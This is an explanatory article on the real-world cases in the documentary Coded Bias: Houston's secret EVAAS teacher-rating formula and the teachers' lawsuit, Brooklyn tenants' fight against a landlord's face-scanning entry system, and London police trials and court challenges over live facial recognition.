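# The real-world cases in the documentary Coded Bias: Houston, Brooklyn, London and China

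## The film and its earliest case: Houston teachers scored by a secret formula

*Coded Bias* is a documentary by Shalini Kantayya about automated systems that judge people and the people who challenge those systems. It premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2020, and PBS, the US public broadcaster, first aired it on March 22, 2021. According to PBS's page for *Coded Bias* (2021), the film centers on the story of Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab.

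Buolamwini tells the beginning of that story in PBS's *Coded Bias*. As a student, she built a mirror meant to lay a lion's face, or Serena Williams's, over her reflection. The face-tracking software worked poorly until she put on a white mask. She then looked at the photographs developers use to train such software and found mostly men and mostly lighter-skinned people. The film follows her as she tests commercial products, founds an advocacy group called the Algorithmic Justice League, and testifies before Congress.

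Kantayya connects this to a wider argument about power and secrecy, made mainly by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who left a hedge fund and became a critic of automated scoring. O'Neil sees the problem as one of who owns the code. Companies and public bodies use it to score people who often don't know they are being scored and have nowhere to appeal. She calls this "powerful people scoring powerless people." Biased results are part of the complaint, but accurate ones would not resolve it. Buolamwini says that a system that classified her perfectly would still make surveillance easier.

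Besides Houston's teachers, the film covers Brooklyn tenants whose landlord wanted a face-scanning entry system, police cameras in London, and social credit and surveillance in China. It also covers, more briefly, a person on probation in Philadelphia whom an algorithm had labeled high-risk.

Several of these cases involve facial recognition. The software finds a face in an image and converts it into a set of numbers, called a template, so that two pictures of the same person give similar numbers. It then compares that template with stored ones and computes a similarity score for each pair. Whoever runs the system chooses a threshold, and the software reports a match when a score exceeds it. Lowering the threshold produces more correct matches but also more false ones. Verification compares a face with one claimed identity, as a phone does when it unlocks, while identification searches many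 stored faces, each of which adds another chance of a wrong match.

*Gender Shades*, the 2018 study by Buolamwini and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, measured how often products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ correctly guessed a person's gender from a photograph. It did not measure verification or identification. The worst product was wrong about roughly 35% of darker-skinned women, while none was wrong about more than 1% of lighter-skinned men.

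### How Houston scored its teachers

The Houston case concerns a formula that scored teachers using their pupils' test results, rather than facial recognition. In 2010 the Houston Independent School District (Houston ISD), the largest in Texas, began building what it called a "data driven" system for appraising teachers. Part of each appraisal would come from a value-added model, a statistical estimate of a teacher's effect on pupils' test-score growth. Growth seemed fairer than raw results, which depend heavily on which pupils a teacher has. The district licensed a proprietary model, the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), from the software company SAS. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) gives the fullest public account of how Houston used it. Student performance made up 50% of a teacher's appraisal from 2012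 to 2014 and 30% in 2014–15.

EVAAS began with the average growth in test scores of a teacher's pupils and compared it with the statewide average for the same grade or course. A score of zero meant that the pupils had grown as much as the average. SAS's software then allowed for chance. A teacher with few pupils can get a very high or very low score by luck, so each score came with a standard error, a measure of how uncertain it was. Dividing the score by its standard error gave the Teacher Gain Index, and the index decided the rating:

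| Teacher Gain Index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Less than −2 | Well below |

Suppose two teachers both score −3.0, so their pupils fell equally far short of the average. A standard error of 1.4 gives the first teacher an index of −2.14 and a rating of "well below," while a standard error of 1.6 gives the second an index of −1.88 and a rating of "below." Jesse Rothstein, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, and an expert witness for the teachers, told the court there was no meaningful difference between an index of −2.01 and one of −1.99.

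In Houston that small difference could matter a great deal, because the district defined an "ineffective" teacher by an index of −2.0 or lower. In 2012 it made insufficient growth in value-added data a ground for not renewing a contract. The same year it set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of its ineffective teachers, which meant parting with 85% of them. Houston ISD's *Board Monitoring Update on EVAAS, Teacher Retention, and Percent of Students* (2014) gives the results, and its retention figures also yield the share of all teachers who left:

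| School year | "Ineffective" teachers | Left the district | Share who left | Share of all teachers who left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 755 | 153 | 20.3% | 16.6% |
| 2012–13 | 1,099 | 268 | 24.4% | 17.4% |
| 2013–14 | 805 | 201 | 25.0% | 18.1% |

The district never came close to its goal. It counted teachers as "exited" if they had left the district for any reason, and the exit rate for low-rated teachers was only four to seven percentage points higher than for teachers overall. In 2013–14, only 4,457 of Houston's 12,374 teachers had an EVAAS score, because many subjects and grades lacked enough standardized tests.

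Still, low scores put individual teachers' jobs at risk. The union's president, Zeph Capo, said the district had pushed out twelve members over low scores between 2012 and 2014. All twelve had continuing contracts, which have no end date, and all resigned, retired or moved to other posts before any termination hearing. Some had letters saying that the school board had accepted a recommendation to terminate them, with value-added scores among the reasons. The district also approved severance packages for dozens of teachers it had proposed to remove for poor performance and lack of student progress.

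A teacher who suspected a mistake had little recourse. The district acknowledged that errors could occur, but told teachers that SAS could not recalculate one score alone. SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which the district would have to pay for again and which might change every other teacher's report.

### The lawsuit and the ruling of May 2017

Seven teachers and their union, the Houston Federation of Teachers, sued in federal court in the spring of 2014, and the number of individual plaintiffs later rose to nine. One of the original seven was Daniel Santos, the sixth-grade social studies teacher whom Kantayya interviews. Santos had won awards and received excellent reviews from several administrators when EVAAS rated him ineffective. The Texas Tribune (2014) quoted his complaint that his pupils' tests did not match the curriculum. The district's own documents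 give this some support. Texas gave its state social studies test in the eighth grade, so for sixth-graders Houston ran EVAAS on results from Stanford and Aprenda, commercial tests that rank pupils against a reference group.

On May 4, 2017, Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith ruled on the district's motion for summary judgment, a request to decide claims without a trial because no important fact is in dispute. Smith denied the motion on one claim and granted it on three.

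The surviving claim concerned procedural due process, the constitutional right to notice and a fair chance to answer before the state takes a protected interest such as a job. The federal appeals court for Texas, the Fifth Circuit, had long required schools to explain a dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any error. Houston could not do so. SAS kept its code secret even from the district, the district never audited the scores, and the district's own witness conceded that teachers could not reproduce them. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses’ Findings about the EVAAS*, SAS let Rothstein read its code on a laptop in its lawyer's office, but he still could not replicate the results.

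Smith relied on a 1982 Fifth Circuit decision about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after urine tests found traces of cocaine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and the appeals court overturned the dismissals. Smith thought the teachers' case was stronger in one respect, because laboratories agree on how to detect a drug but researchers do not agree on how to measure good teaching. The district objected that the Constitution could not force SAS to give up its trade secrets. Smith agreed but said the remedy was to drop the policy without disclosing the secrets. He rejected the argument that a hearing officer might disregard the score, saying this "beggars belief" in a district with an 85% removal goal.

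This claim was narrow. Smith used "accuracy" to mean that SAS had run its own formula correctly on the right data. The teachers' second claim, under substantive due process, covered whether the formula measured good teaching. Substantive due process requires a public policy to have some rational link to a legitimate aim. Smith ruled against the teachers on this claim, holding that even if all their criticisms were true, the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools which may produce only marginal results."

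Smith also dismissed the claim that EVAAS was unconstitutionally vague, because teachers knew that a low score could cost them their jobs, and a rule can be unfair or prone to error without being vague. The last claim, under equal protection, was that the district made principals align their classroom ratings with EVAAS scores. Santos makes a similar charge in the film when he says that the computer "canceled" what administrators had seen. The district denied having such a policy. Smith found the facts open to dispute but dismissed the claim because aligning ratings did not sort teachers into groups in the way that an equal protection claim requires.

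### How good was the formula?

In its defense, the district told the court that 42 states and the District of Columbia used some measure of student performance in evaluating teachers, and that much of the academic community endorsed value-added models. Rothstein himself agreed under questioning that there was "pretty good evidence" of a correlation between EVAAS scores and teachers' real effect on test results. In 2014, the economists Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff used school and tax records of more than a million children in a large city and found that pupils of teachers with high value-added scores were more likely to go to college and earned more as adults. Rothstein has disputed how much of the difference the teachers caused, and the study did not test EVAAS.

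The findings of Rothstein and the teachers' other expert, Audrey Amrein-Beardsley of Arizona State University, who summarized them for the National Education Policy Center, count against this. Rothstein built a different value-added model, ran it on Houston's data, and got quite different rankings. He found that EVAAS ratings were especially volatile from year to year and concluded that EVAAS overstated their precision, so it too often marked teachers as different from the average. Teachers whose pupils already had very high scores seldom earned high ratings, apparently because the tests left those pupils little room to improve. Teachers of pupils still learning English also got lower ratings, though the experts could not tell whether EVAAS was biased or those teachers were less effective.

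Both experts worked for one side, and no trial tested their conclusions. But the criticisms are compatible with Rothstein's concession. Scores can track teaching quality across thousands of teachers, where errors largely cancel out, and still be wrong about a great many individual teachers, so value-added models are much easier to defend as a research tool than as grounds for firing someone.

### The settlement, and what the film makes of the case

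The two sides settled in October 2017. *Federal Suit Settlement*, from the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the national union, reported that the district had agreed not to use value-added scores to terminate a teacher who could not independently test or challenge the score. The district also agreed to set up a panel with faculty members to advise on appraisals, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. The promise about scores covered only termination, and it required little of the district at the time. Houston had ended its contract with SAS in 2016 and had not replaced it, according to *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017).

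In the film, O'Neil says that a judge found the teachers' due process rights violated because "they were fired under some explanation that no one could understand." This overstates the outcome. Smith decided that the district was not entitled to win without a trial, and the case settled before one took place, so he never entered judgment for the teachers. He also did not need to find that the district had fired any of them, since a realistic threat to their jobs was enough for the injunction they wanted. O'Neil is more accurate about the reasoning, as Smith did write that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. *Houston, We Have a Lawsuit* (Paige and Amrein-Beardsley, 2020) also overstates the outcome in its abstract, which says first that the teachers had established a viable claim and then that the court found their rights violated.

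O'Neil then asks why the argument hasn't spread to every hidden algorithm that matters in people's lives. The law that Smith applied explains much of this. The Fourteenth Amendment binds public bodies, not private lenders or employers, and it protects only certain interests. Houston's teachers had contracts, but in 2016 a federal court in Tennessee had held that teachers had no protected interest in a bonus based on a similar SAS score. Wisconsin's highest court had allowed judges to use a risk-assessment tool in sentencing as long as it did not determine the result. A trial court's ruling also does not bind other courts, and by settling, the parties gave up the chance of an appeals decision that would have carried more authority.

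Santos got a bad rating and feared for his job, but the evidence indicates that he kept it. PBS's discussion guide for the film and some press reports describe him as a teacher whom Houston fired. In *High Stakes Testing a Scam* (2014), a letter for the national union, the AFT, Santos wrote that his job was "being threatened" and signed as a teacher at Jackson Middle School. Sawchuk (2014) reported in *Houston Union Sues District Over ‘Value Added’ Evaluations* that, according to the complaint, the district had put some of the plaintiffs on improvement plans, which is a step short of dismissal. In the film Santos says "I'm still here." The union's 2017 release calls him a teacher at Navarro Middle School, which is the same school, renamed by the district in 2016.

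### Teacher evaluation in Houston since the state takeover

Santos was apparently still teaching there in the 2023–24 school year, when Houston Public Media quoted a Daniel Santos as a Houston ISD teacher and vice president of the union. The story does not mention the lawsuit, but the name, employer and union all match. By then he was criticizing a different rating system. Texas had taken over the district in 2023 and installed a superintendent, Mike Miles, who wanted a new way to rate teachers. The union sued again, arguing that the district had skipped the consultation with teachers and community members that state law requires, Houston Landing reported. After a court temporarily blocked the plan, the district switched to a state-approved system built around short classroom visits, or "spot observations." Santos called these inconsistent and "worthless." An assistant principal told Houston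 Public Media that supervisors had ordered lower scores to match those of a district review team, which is close to what the 2014 plaintiffs had alleged about EVAAS.

Officials approved a replacement, the Teacher Excellence System, in March 2025, according to *Houston ISD retains majority of high-performing teachers* (Gardner, 2025). The district's 2025–26 guidebook bases 45% of the rating on classroom observation, 35% on student outcomes, 15% on planning and professionalism, and 5% on a school-wide plan (Houston ISD, 2025). For reading and math in most lower grades, one outcome measure is the share of pupils who make at least 0.6 of a year's expected growth by midyear. The district ranks each teacher's result against those of colleagues in the same group of courses and awards points by rank. It then ranks teachers' total scores and aims to rate 3% of teachers "unsatisfactory" and another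 37% "progressing," however well they all teach.

These ratings now set salaries. *HISD's New Pay-for-Performance Model, Explained* lists pay of $70,000 to $101,000 for 2026–27, and the district defends the fixed shares in it as a guard against inflated ratings. Miles has complained that almost 97% of American teachers count as proficient. Critics quoted in Houston Landing's *HISD to launch 'largest pay-for-performance plan in the nation' in fall 2026* expected unhealthy competition between colleagues. The state takeover was still in force in September 2026, when Dey and Reid (2026) reported in *Houston ISD's state takeover playbook is costing a fortune* that other Texas districts were copying Houston's methods despite the expense.

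The new system is more open than EVAAS was. The district publishes the weights and cut-offs, so a teacher with her pupils' results can work out her own percentages. She can't use them to work out her rank, because that depends on everyone else's results, and a correction to one colleague's figures could still push her across a cut-off. Smith had objected to the same dependence in EVAAS, writing that the accuracy of one score "hinges upon the accuracy of all."

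EVAAS remained in use elsewhere after Houston stopped using it. In 2025 Tennessee still rated teachers with SAS's model, under the name TVAAS, and North Carolina, Ohio and Pennsylvania also used growth measures that SAS calculates.

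## Brooklyn: tenants against a face-scanning entry system

The film's Brooklyn case concerns Atlantic Plaza Towers, two buildings with 718 apartments in Brownsville, where most residents are Black. The landlord, Nelson Management Group, wanted to replace the tenants' electronic key fobs with a scanner that would unlock the door when it recognized a resident's face. The tenants objected before the landlord had installed it, unlike Houston's teachers, who challenged a system that had already scored them for years.

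In July 2018 the company asked New York State's housing agency, Homes and Community Renewal, for permission to install the system. It had to ask because the towers are rent-stabilized, which means the law limits rent increases and entitles tenants to renew their leases. Kim (2019) explained in *'Is It Facial Or Is It Racial?'* that owners of rent-regulated apartments built before 1974 need the agency's approval for any "modification in service." The agency had approved key fobs before, but this was the first application it had received for facial recognition.

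Tenants began hearing about the plan in September and had 20 days to respond. Some told amNewYork that the notice reached them after the deadline. In late October, five tenants gathered in a lobby to tell their neighbors. A few days later, management sent them security camera pictures of the gathering, with a warning that the lobby was no place to "solicit, electioneer, hang out or loiter." State law lets tenants meet almost anywhere in their building if they don't block the way, according to Pulse Uganda's *The landlord wants facial recognition in its rent-stabilized buildings. Why?*, a reprint of a New York Times column. Management said the five tenants were blocking the way.

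In January 2019 Brooklyn Legal Services sent the agency an objection on the tenants' behalf and asked for more time. The company held a presentation in February. Tenants said in Legal Services NYC's *Brooklyn Tenants File Legal Opposition to Landlord's Application to Install Facial Recognition* (2019) that the company's representative could not answer basic questions about who would hold the data. On May 1 the lawyers filed a formal opposition for 134 tenants and requested a hearing. Nearly 350 tenants had objected by then, through the lawyers or on their own. The agency had no deadline for deciding.

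### What the scanner would do and store

The entry system, StoneLock Go, used infrared light to take thousands of measurements from beneath the skin, such as the shape of the bones, according to The Real Deal's *Big rent-stabilized landlord sees backlash over facial recognition*. Residents would enroll with a first scan.

A flyer promised tenants that they would "touch nothing and show only your face." Without a card or code to show who someone is, a scanner has to search everyone enrolled, so this was apparently identification rather than verification. It still differs from police use of cameras to look for a few wanted people among thousands of passers-by, where a false match can get a stranger stopped. At an apartment door, most of the people scanned are enrolled, and the more likely harm is a missed match, which leaves a resident outside. A false match would let in someone who doesn't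 live there. If 1,500 residents each came home twice a day and the scanner missed one face in 200, it would refuse residents entry 15 times a day.

The tenants and StoneLock disagreed about what the system would keep. The tenants said in their filing that it would photograph everyone who entered, enrolled or not, and that the landlord also wanted permission to collect guests' biometric data. StoneLock told The Real Deal that the scanner took no photographs and registered only about 5% of a face, though its privacy policy allowed for images of people who opted in. Its chief executive, Colleen Dunlap, told amNewYork that photographs could be switched on or off, that the system could delete data at once, and that the customer controlled all of it. The data stored would therefore have depended largely on settings that the landlord chose and could later change.

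### The two sides' arguments and the evidence

Nelson Management said its only aim was safety. It said that fobs could be lost or copied, and that its supplier had assured it the data was "fully encrypted" and never exposed to third parties. Some residents agreed. Miriam Moussiliou, the mother of a young boy, welcomed the plan in CBS New York's *Residents At Brooklyn High Rise Fighting Plan* because she wanted to know who was coming in and out.

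Opponents replied that the towers already had a guard, 24-hour cameras, and fob-operated doors. Legal Services NYC said the landlord had not identified any safety problem that would justify more security. The encryption claim relied on the supplier's assurance, and it didn't address many tenants' worry about how the landlord himself would use the data.

The accuracy argument was plausible, but the evidence for it was indirect, since none of it measured how StoneLock would have worked in Brownsville. About 90% of the tenants were people of color and 80% were women, the groups for whom researchers had found the highest error rates. The tenants cited *Gender Shades*, which had tested other companies' products on a different task, guessing gender. *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* (Guerrero, 2026) cites a broader 2019 study by the National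 Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. That study found that many algorithms were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify people who were not white, especially Black women. But it used ordinary photographs rather than infrared scans, and the largest gaps were in false matches, which would let strangers in rather than lock residents out.

The notices tenants received, some with pictures attached, were evidence that management used its cameras to police their behavior. According to Legal Services NYC, management complained about tenants taking out garbage, children playing in the hallway, and neighbors discussing the StoneLock application. BK Reader reported that tenants also received emails describing packages they had carried in and warning that space heaters were not allowed. *Automating Gentrification in Times of Crisis* (McElroy, 2023) reports that the fobs were already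 linked to photographs the landlord required, so face scans would have extended the existing tracking of residents.

Many tenants suspected that the system was meant to attract wealthier renters, or to catch lease violations that could justify evictions. The complex was in a gentrifying area, and some apartments were due to become eligible for market rents. This gave the landlord a possible motive but does not prove that he acted on it, and Nelson denied it.

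The lawyers also argued from housing law. When the agency approved key fobs, it had barred owners from keeping confidential information such as Social Security numbers in the fob database, and a face template seemed at least as sensitive. Rent-stabilized tenants are also entitled to renew on the same terms, and handing over biometric data would be a new term. Samar Katnani, one of the lawyers, told CityLab (2019) that the landlord had made clear nobody could opt out.

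### The film's account and the landlord's withdrawal

Tranae Moran, who grew up in the towers, is the tenant who speaks most for the campaign. In the film, residents show Buolamwini one of the camera stills that management sends out, with people circled and their apartment numbers written in. Moran says the landlord meant to add face scans to the existing surveillance, turning the place into "Fort Knox, a jail, Rikers Island." Another tenant asks why the landlord didn't start with a building in Lower Manhattan where people pay $5,000 a month.

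Buolamwini asks the tenants how she can help. She and other AI researchers wrote in support of the May filing, and later that month she told a House committee that Brooklyn tenants were protesting "an unnecessary face recognition entry system."

The dispute ended in November 2019, according to The Real Deal's *Brooklyn landlord nixes plans to use facial recognition software* (2019). Tenants were meeting representatives of elected officials who had proposed laws on the subject when Robert Nelson, the company's president, arrived unannounced and told them he was dropping the plan. The next day the company said it would withdraw its application, Gothamist reported.

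Nelson voluntarily withdrew the application. The agency never ruled on it and no court heard the case, so the tenants' arguments about privacy, bias and lease terms remain undecided. In the film, Buolamwini reads the tenants a poem that ends with "The victory is ours," but a tenant warns that nothing stops the landlord from trying again. Fabian Rogers, who organized the campaign with Moran, called the announcement a "great half step" and wanted legislation to follow.

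### The Tenant Data Privacy Act

The New York City Council passed the Tenant Data Privacy Act in April 2021. It covers apartment buildings with any kind of keyless entry, including fobs, cards, phone apps and biometrics. An owner must first give tenants a privacy notice and get each tenant's consent. The owner may then collect only the kinds of data the Act lists, such as a name and apartment number. The list includes biometric data, as Biometric Update's *Another hyper-focused biometric privacy law* noted, so the Act permits face entry if tenants consent.

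Once the system is running, the owner must protect the data, may not sell it, and may not use entry records to harass or evict anyone. The Act generally requires owners to destroy or anonymize those records within 90 days. It took effect on July 29, 2021, but owners of existing systems had until January 1, 2023 to comply, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *New York City Enacts Tenant Data Privacy Act*. The firm's list of owners' main duties does not include offering tenants another way to enter. A tenant who refuses a scan would apparently have to argue that consent is meaningless unless the owner also offers a key or fob.

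The Act would have helped at Atlantic Plaza, where the landlord planned to make scanning compulsory, but its enforcement is weak. Tenants can sue for $200 to $1,000 or their actual losses if their data is sold unlawfully, according to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck. That right does not cover scanning faces without consent. Owners may also hand over data when the law requires it. In 2019, the tenants' lawyers worried that the police and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could access the data. Guerrero reports that ICE has since subpoenaed landlords for tenants' information, sometimes without legal justification.

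### Bills to ban biometric entry

The tenants in the film wanted a state ban, then a federal one. Lawmakers have proposed bans at the city, state and federal levels, but with little success so far.

In 2024, New York City Council member Pierina Sanchez introduced a bill to outlaw biometric systems that identify tenants or their guests. It had 27 sponsors, a majority of the 51-member Council, but lapsed at the end of the session (intro.nyc, *NYC Council Introduction 425*, 2024). Sanchez reintroduced it in January 2026, and a committee held a hearing on March 2 but put off a decision. By August, a separate bill to ban face scanning of customers in shops and venues had 28 sponsors and the support of Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration. A companion bill by Sanchez, apparently the housing ban, had neither a majority nor the backing of the city's consumer protection commissioner, according to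 Lane (2026), in *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'*.

The main state bill arose directly from the Brownsville dispute. State Senator Brad Hoylman and Assemblywoman Latrice Walker, whose district includes part of the neighborhood, first introduced it in 2019 to stop landlords from using facial recognition on residential premises. The current Assembly version has been in the Housing Committee since January 2026, according to Legilist's *A 6363* (2025), and the Senate version is also in committee.

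A newer and more detailed state bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the multiple dwelling law* (2026), would ban new biometric entry systems and give owners two years to stop using existing ones. It would also require a fob, card, digital key or passcode at the building's entrance and a non-electronic way in for tenants who need one for religious reasons. Senator Brian Kavanagh introduced the bill on June 1, and it went to the Senate Rules Committee the same day. Another bill, limiting the data that entry systems may gather, passed the Senate in May 2025 but died in the Assembly. FastDemocracy's *S 955* (2025) shows that it was back in the Senate Rules Committee by June 5, 2026. The legislature's two-year session ends with 2026, after which sponsors have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed.

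Representatives Yvette Clarke, Ayanna Pressley and Rashida Tlaib announced the first No Biometric Barriers Housing Act in July 2019, four months before Nelson backed down. They introduced the latest version, the *No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act of 2025*, in April 2025, and it was still in the House Financial Services Committee a year later. It would bar owners of federally assisted housing from using biometric recognition for surveillance or in ways that hinder fair access to housing. Rent stabilization is not federal assistance, so it would not by itself bring Atlantic Plaza under the ban.

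### Face entry in New York housing today

Some New York landlords use these systems, but nobody knows how many because owners don't have to register them. Guerrero found 182 apartments rented since 2021 whose listings on the property site StreetEasy advertised facial recognition. Most known installations are in expensive buildings, including a 42-story tower in the Financial District, which is in Lower Manhattan, the area the tenant in the film had suggested. This complicates the film's claim that the most invasive technology reaches poor neighborhoods first. Renters who choose a building for its face entry are also in a different position from long-standing tenants who have it imposed on them.

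Some lower-income buildings had facial recognition years before the Brownsville dispute. McElroy writes that Knickerbocker Village, a 1,600-unit affordable complex on the Lower East Side, installed it in 2013, as did Taino Towers in East Harlem. By 2023, McElroy adds, Knickerbocker's tenants had not managed to get it removed. But Guerrero lists both complexes among the places where owners backed down after tenants resisted. McElroy gives the date and the manufacturer, which makes the earlier installations credible, but the owners may have removed the systems since.

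Moran and Rogers later founded the Ocean Hill-Brownsville Alliance, which helps other tenants oppose facial recognition. They have also worked with McElroy on Landlord Tech Watch, a project that maps the technology landlords use and publishes guides to it for tenants.

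## London: police cameras from trial to routine use

The London police began scanning faces in public in 2016, before most of the legal argument took place, whereas the Brooklyn tenants stopped a scanner before it was installed. The police use live facial recognition, in which cameras scan everyone who passes and software immediately compares each face with a watchlist, a set of images of people the police are looking for at that deployment. When the software finds a match, it alerts officers, who decide whether to stop the person. A false alert is a match to the wrong person.

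The Metropolitan Police (the Met) ran ten trials between 2016 and 2019, beginning at the Notting Hill Carnival and ending in Romford, in east London. Two University of Essex academics, Fussey and Murray, observed the last six. They report in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) that the Met announced these trials in advance, usually by several days, and put up signs near the cameras. That openness helps explain why Kantayya could film in Britain. American police searches of stored photographs, which the film also criticizes, happen out of public view.

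### The man with the covered face and the schoolboy

The film follows Silkie Carlo, director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, as she and her colleagues stand near a police van and warn passers-by about the cameras. One man covers his face as he walks past. An officer says this gives the police grounds to stop him, and he receives a fine.

The police stopped the man because he had covered his face, but the £90 penalty was formally for his behavior after the stop. A viewer could easily conclude that he was fined for hiding his face. The police told Fussey and Murray that he had become aggressive and abusive, while Carlo told them that officers had goaded him and that he had apparently sworn. One of the researchers watched unreleased media footage, which shows the confrontation escalating. It also shows an officer photographing the man with a handheld device, with no sign of his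 consent, to check him against the watchlist, which he was not on.

Police instructions about people who avoided the cameras changed during the trials. At Stratford, commanders told officers that turning away from the cameras was not suspicious in itself. By Romford, officers could check the identity of anyone whose avoidance they found suspicious. The first Romford trial led to eight arrests, only two of them from camera alerts. Four of the other six were arrests of people who had avoided the cameras. One of the four was wanted for a serious offense, which gives the police's approach some support, but the other three faced drug charges unrelated to the watchlist. Fussey and Murray objected that the Met could not claim people had consented to a trial if it treated refusal as suspicious.

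In another scene, four plainclothes officers stop a 14-year-old Black boy in school uniform after an alert. The campaigners say the officers searched and fingerprinted him, then let him go after 10 or 15 minutes because he was the wrong person.

### Were 98% of the matches wrong?

Carlo says in the film that 98% of the matches pointed to innocent people. Her group got the figures from the police through freedom of information requests. The Herald reported the underlying counts as 102 false matches and two correct ones. The total of 104 equals the number of alerts in the Met's first three trials, 96 of which came from the 2017 carnival. Neither correct match led to an arrest, because one person was no longer wanted and the other was a "fixated individual" at a Remembrance Day event.

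The 98% figure was therefore accurate for those trials. But the Met used an apparently weaker algorithm in them, which it replaced before the Romford trials.

The Met preferred a different measure and said in 2019 that its software made a mistake in only about one case in 1,000. This figure differs from Carlo's because the police method divides false alerts by all the faces scanned, whereas Carlo divided them by all alerts.

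Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The software finds 14 of the 20 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else, or about 100 people. The error rate is then 0.1% by the Met's measure, the share of innocent passers-by wrongly flagged, but about 88% by Carlo's, the share of alerts that are false. If the software wrongly flags only one person in 100,000, about one alert in 15 is false. Carlo's measure is more useful to an officer deciding whether to trust an alert, and the Met's is more useful to a passer-by who wants to know the chance of being wrongly flagged.

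Buolamwini testifies in the film that cameras had misidentified more than 2,400 innocent people, another figure from Big Brother Watch. Big Brother Watch (2018) attributed these cases to South Wales Police, which had kept the pictures for a year. Of the 2,685 matches the force's cameras had produced, 2,451 (91%) were wrong. Because the film's British street scenes are all in London, a viewer could easily think the 2,400 were Londoners.

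In a statement reproduced by Statewatch (2018), South Wales Police replied that no such system is completely accurate and that the force had arrested nobody because of a false alert. The force also cited over 2,000 correct matches and 450 arrests, but these came from "Identify," its tool for searching stored photographs, so they do not contradict the figures for live cameras.

### What the Essex researchers saw

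In the six trials they observed, Fussey and Murray counted 42 alerts that officers had a chance to act on. Officers in the control room rejected 16 as not credible and sent colleagues after the other 26 people. Those colleagues lost four in the crowd and stopped 22, of whom eight were the right person and 14 had been misidentified, like the schoolboy.

The software was verifiably right in eight of 42 cases, or 19%. Press coverage, such as Davies (2019), *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police*, turned this into a claim that 81% of those flagged were innocent. That goes further than the evidence, because nobody checked the identities of the 16 people officers had rejected as matches or the four they lost. At least a third of the alerts were wrong, and the true share was probably much higher.

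The study also casts doubt on the police's main reassurance, human review of every alert. Officers reviewed all 22 matches and judged them credible, but 14 were wrong. The researchers described a "presumption to intervene." They also found that out-of-date watchlists led officers to stop some people over serious offenses that the courts had already dealt with.

They concluded that no law explicitly authorized the cameras and that a court might well find the trials unlawful. They had sent a draft to the Met, which chose not to respond.

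### The first lawsuits

In the film, Big Brother Watch and Jenny Jones, a Green member of the House of Lords, sue the Met and the Home Office, the interior ministry. Jones had earlier discovered that the police kept a file on her as a possible "domestic extremist." The film calls the lawsuit the first challenge to police facial recognition anywhere.

Jones and Carlo apparently filed their claim in mid-2018, a few months before Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued South Wales Police. But Bridges's case reached a hearing first, in May 2019, and Big Brother Watch now calls it "the first test case." Jones and Carlo's claim seems to have ended without a ruling. The legal blog Inforrm counts only two major court challenges in England and Wales, Bridges's and one that Carlo joined in 2024.

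Bridges believed that cameras had scanned him while he was Christmas shopping and again at a peaceful protest against the arms trade, according to Fussey and Murray (2023). In August 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached his right to privacy because its rules left officers too much choice about whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also found that the force had done too little to check whether its software was biased. The ruling partly supported Carlo's complaint in the film that police were experimenting without a legal framework, but it left forces free to continue under better rules.

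### Shaun Thompson and the ruling of April 2026

By then, the Met had begun using the cameras in ordinary policing. On February 23, 2024, they flagged Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, near London Bridge on his way home from volunteering with a group that works with young people affected by violence. The software had matched him to his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson. Officers questioned him, asked for proof of identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Big Brother Watch says the officers checked him for scars and tattoos and held him for more than 20 minutes, even though he had shown several identity documents.

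Brothers who look alike are hard for any face-matching software to tell apart. That makes the error easier to understand, but it doesn't explain why the officers carried on after he had shown his documents.

Thompson and Carlo began a legal challenge in May 2024. After reviewing its rules, the Met adopted a new policy that September, and the claim went ahead against that policy alone. Because the Met adopted this policy seven months after the stop, the case did not cover how officers had treated Thompson. The Met separately paid him a settlement.

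Two judges dismissed the claim on April 21, 2026. The official summary of the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) stresses how narrow the question was. Thompson and Carlo argued that the police policy on live facial recognition gave officers too much discretion for its interference with privacy, free expression, and assembly to be "in accordance with the law," as the European Convention on Human Rights requires. They accepted that police have the power to use the technology, and did not argue that the policy was disproportionate.

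The judges disagreed because the policy limits why, against whom, and where the Met may use the cameras:

- **Why:** The Met may deploy them only at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect major events and important sites, or when intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be at a particular place.
- **Whom:** At crime hotspots, a watchlist may include only five categories of people, defined by type of offense or court order.
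- **Where:** The Met divides London into hexagons and scores each on three years of crime data. Those in the top quarter for their local police command count as crime hotspots.

The policy also lets the Met draw on "operational experience" when it chooses hotspots. The claimants called this too subjective, but the judges took it to mean the force's collective knowledge, used alongside crime data, which they considered "a far cry" from one officer's hunch. Senior officers must authorize each deployment and consider whether it is proportionate, including whether it might deter people from lawful protest. The judges concluded that these rules fixed the faults at issue in the Bridges case.

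The hotspot rule limits individual officers more than it does the force. Since the cut-off is relative, about a quarter of the hexagons in each command would qualify even if crime fell everywhere. Big Brother Watch says its expert evidence showed that the Met could use the cameras across most of London. The judges excluded that evidence because it concerned the cameras' reach and effectiveness, which they did not need to decide.

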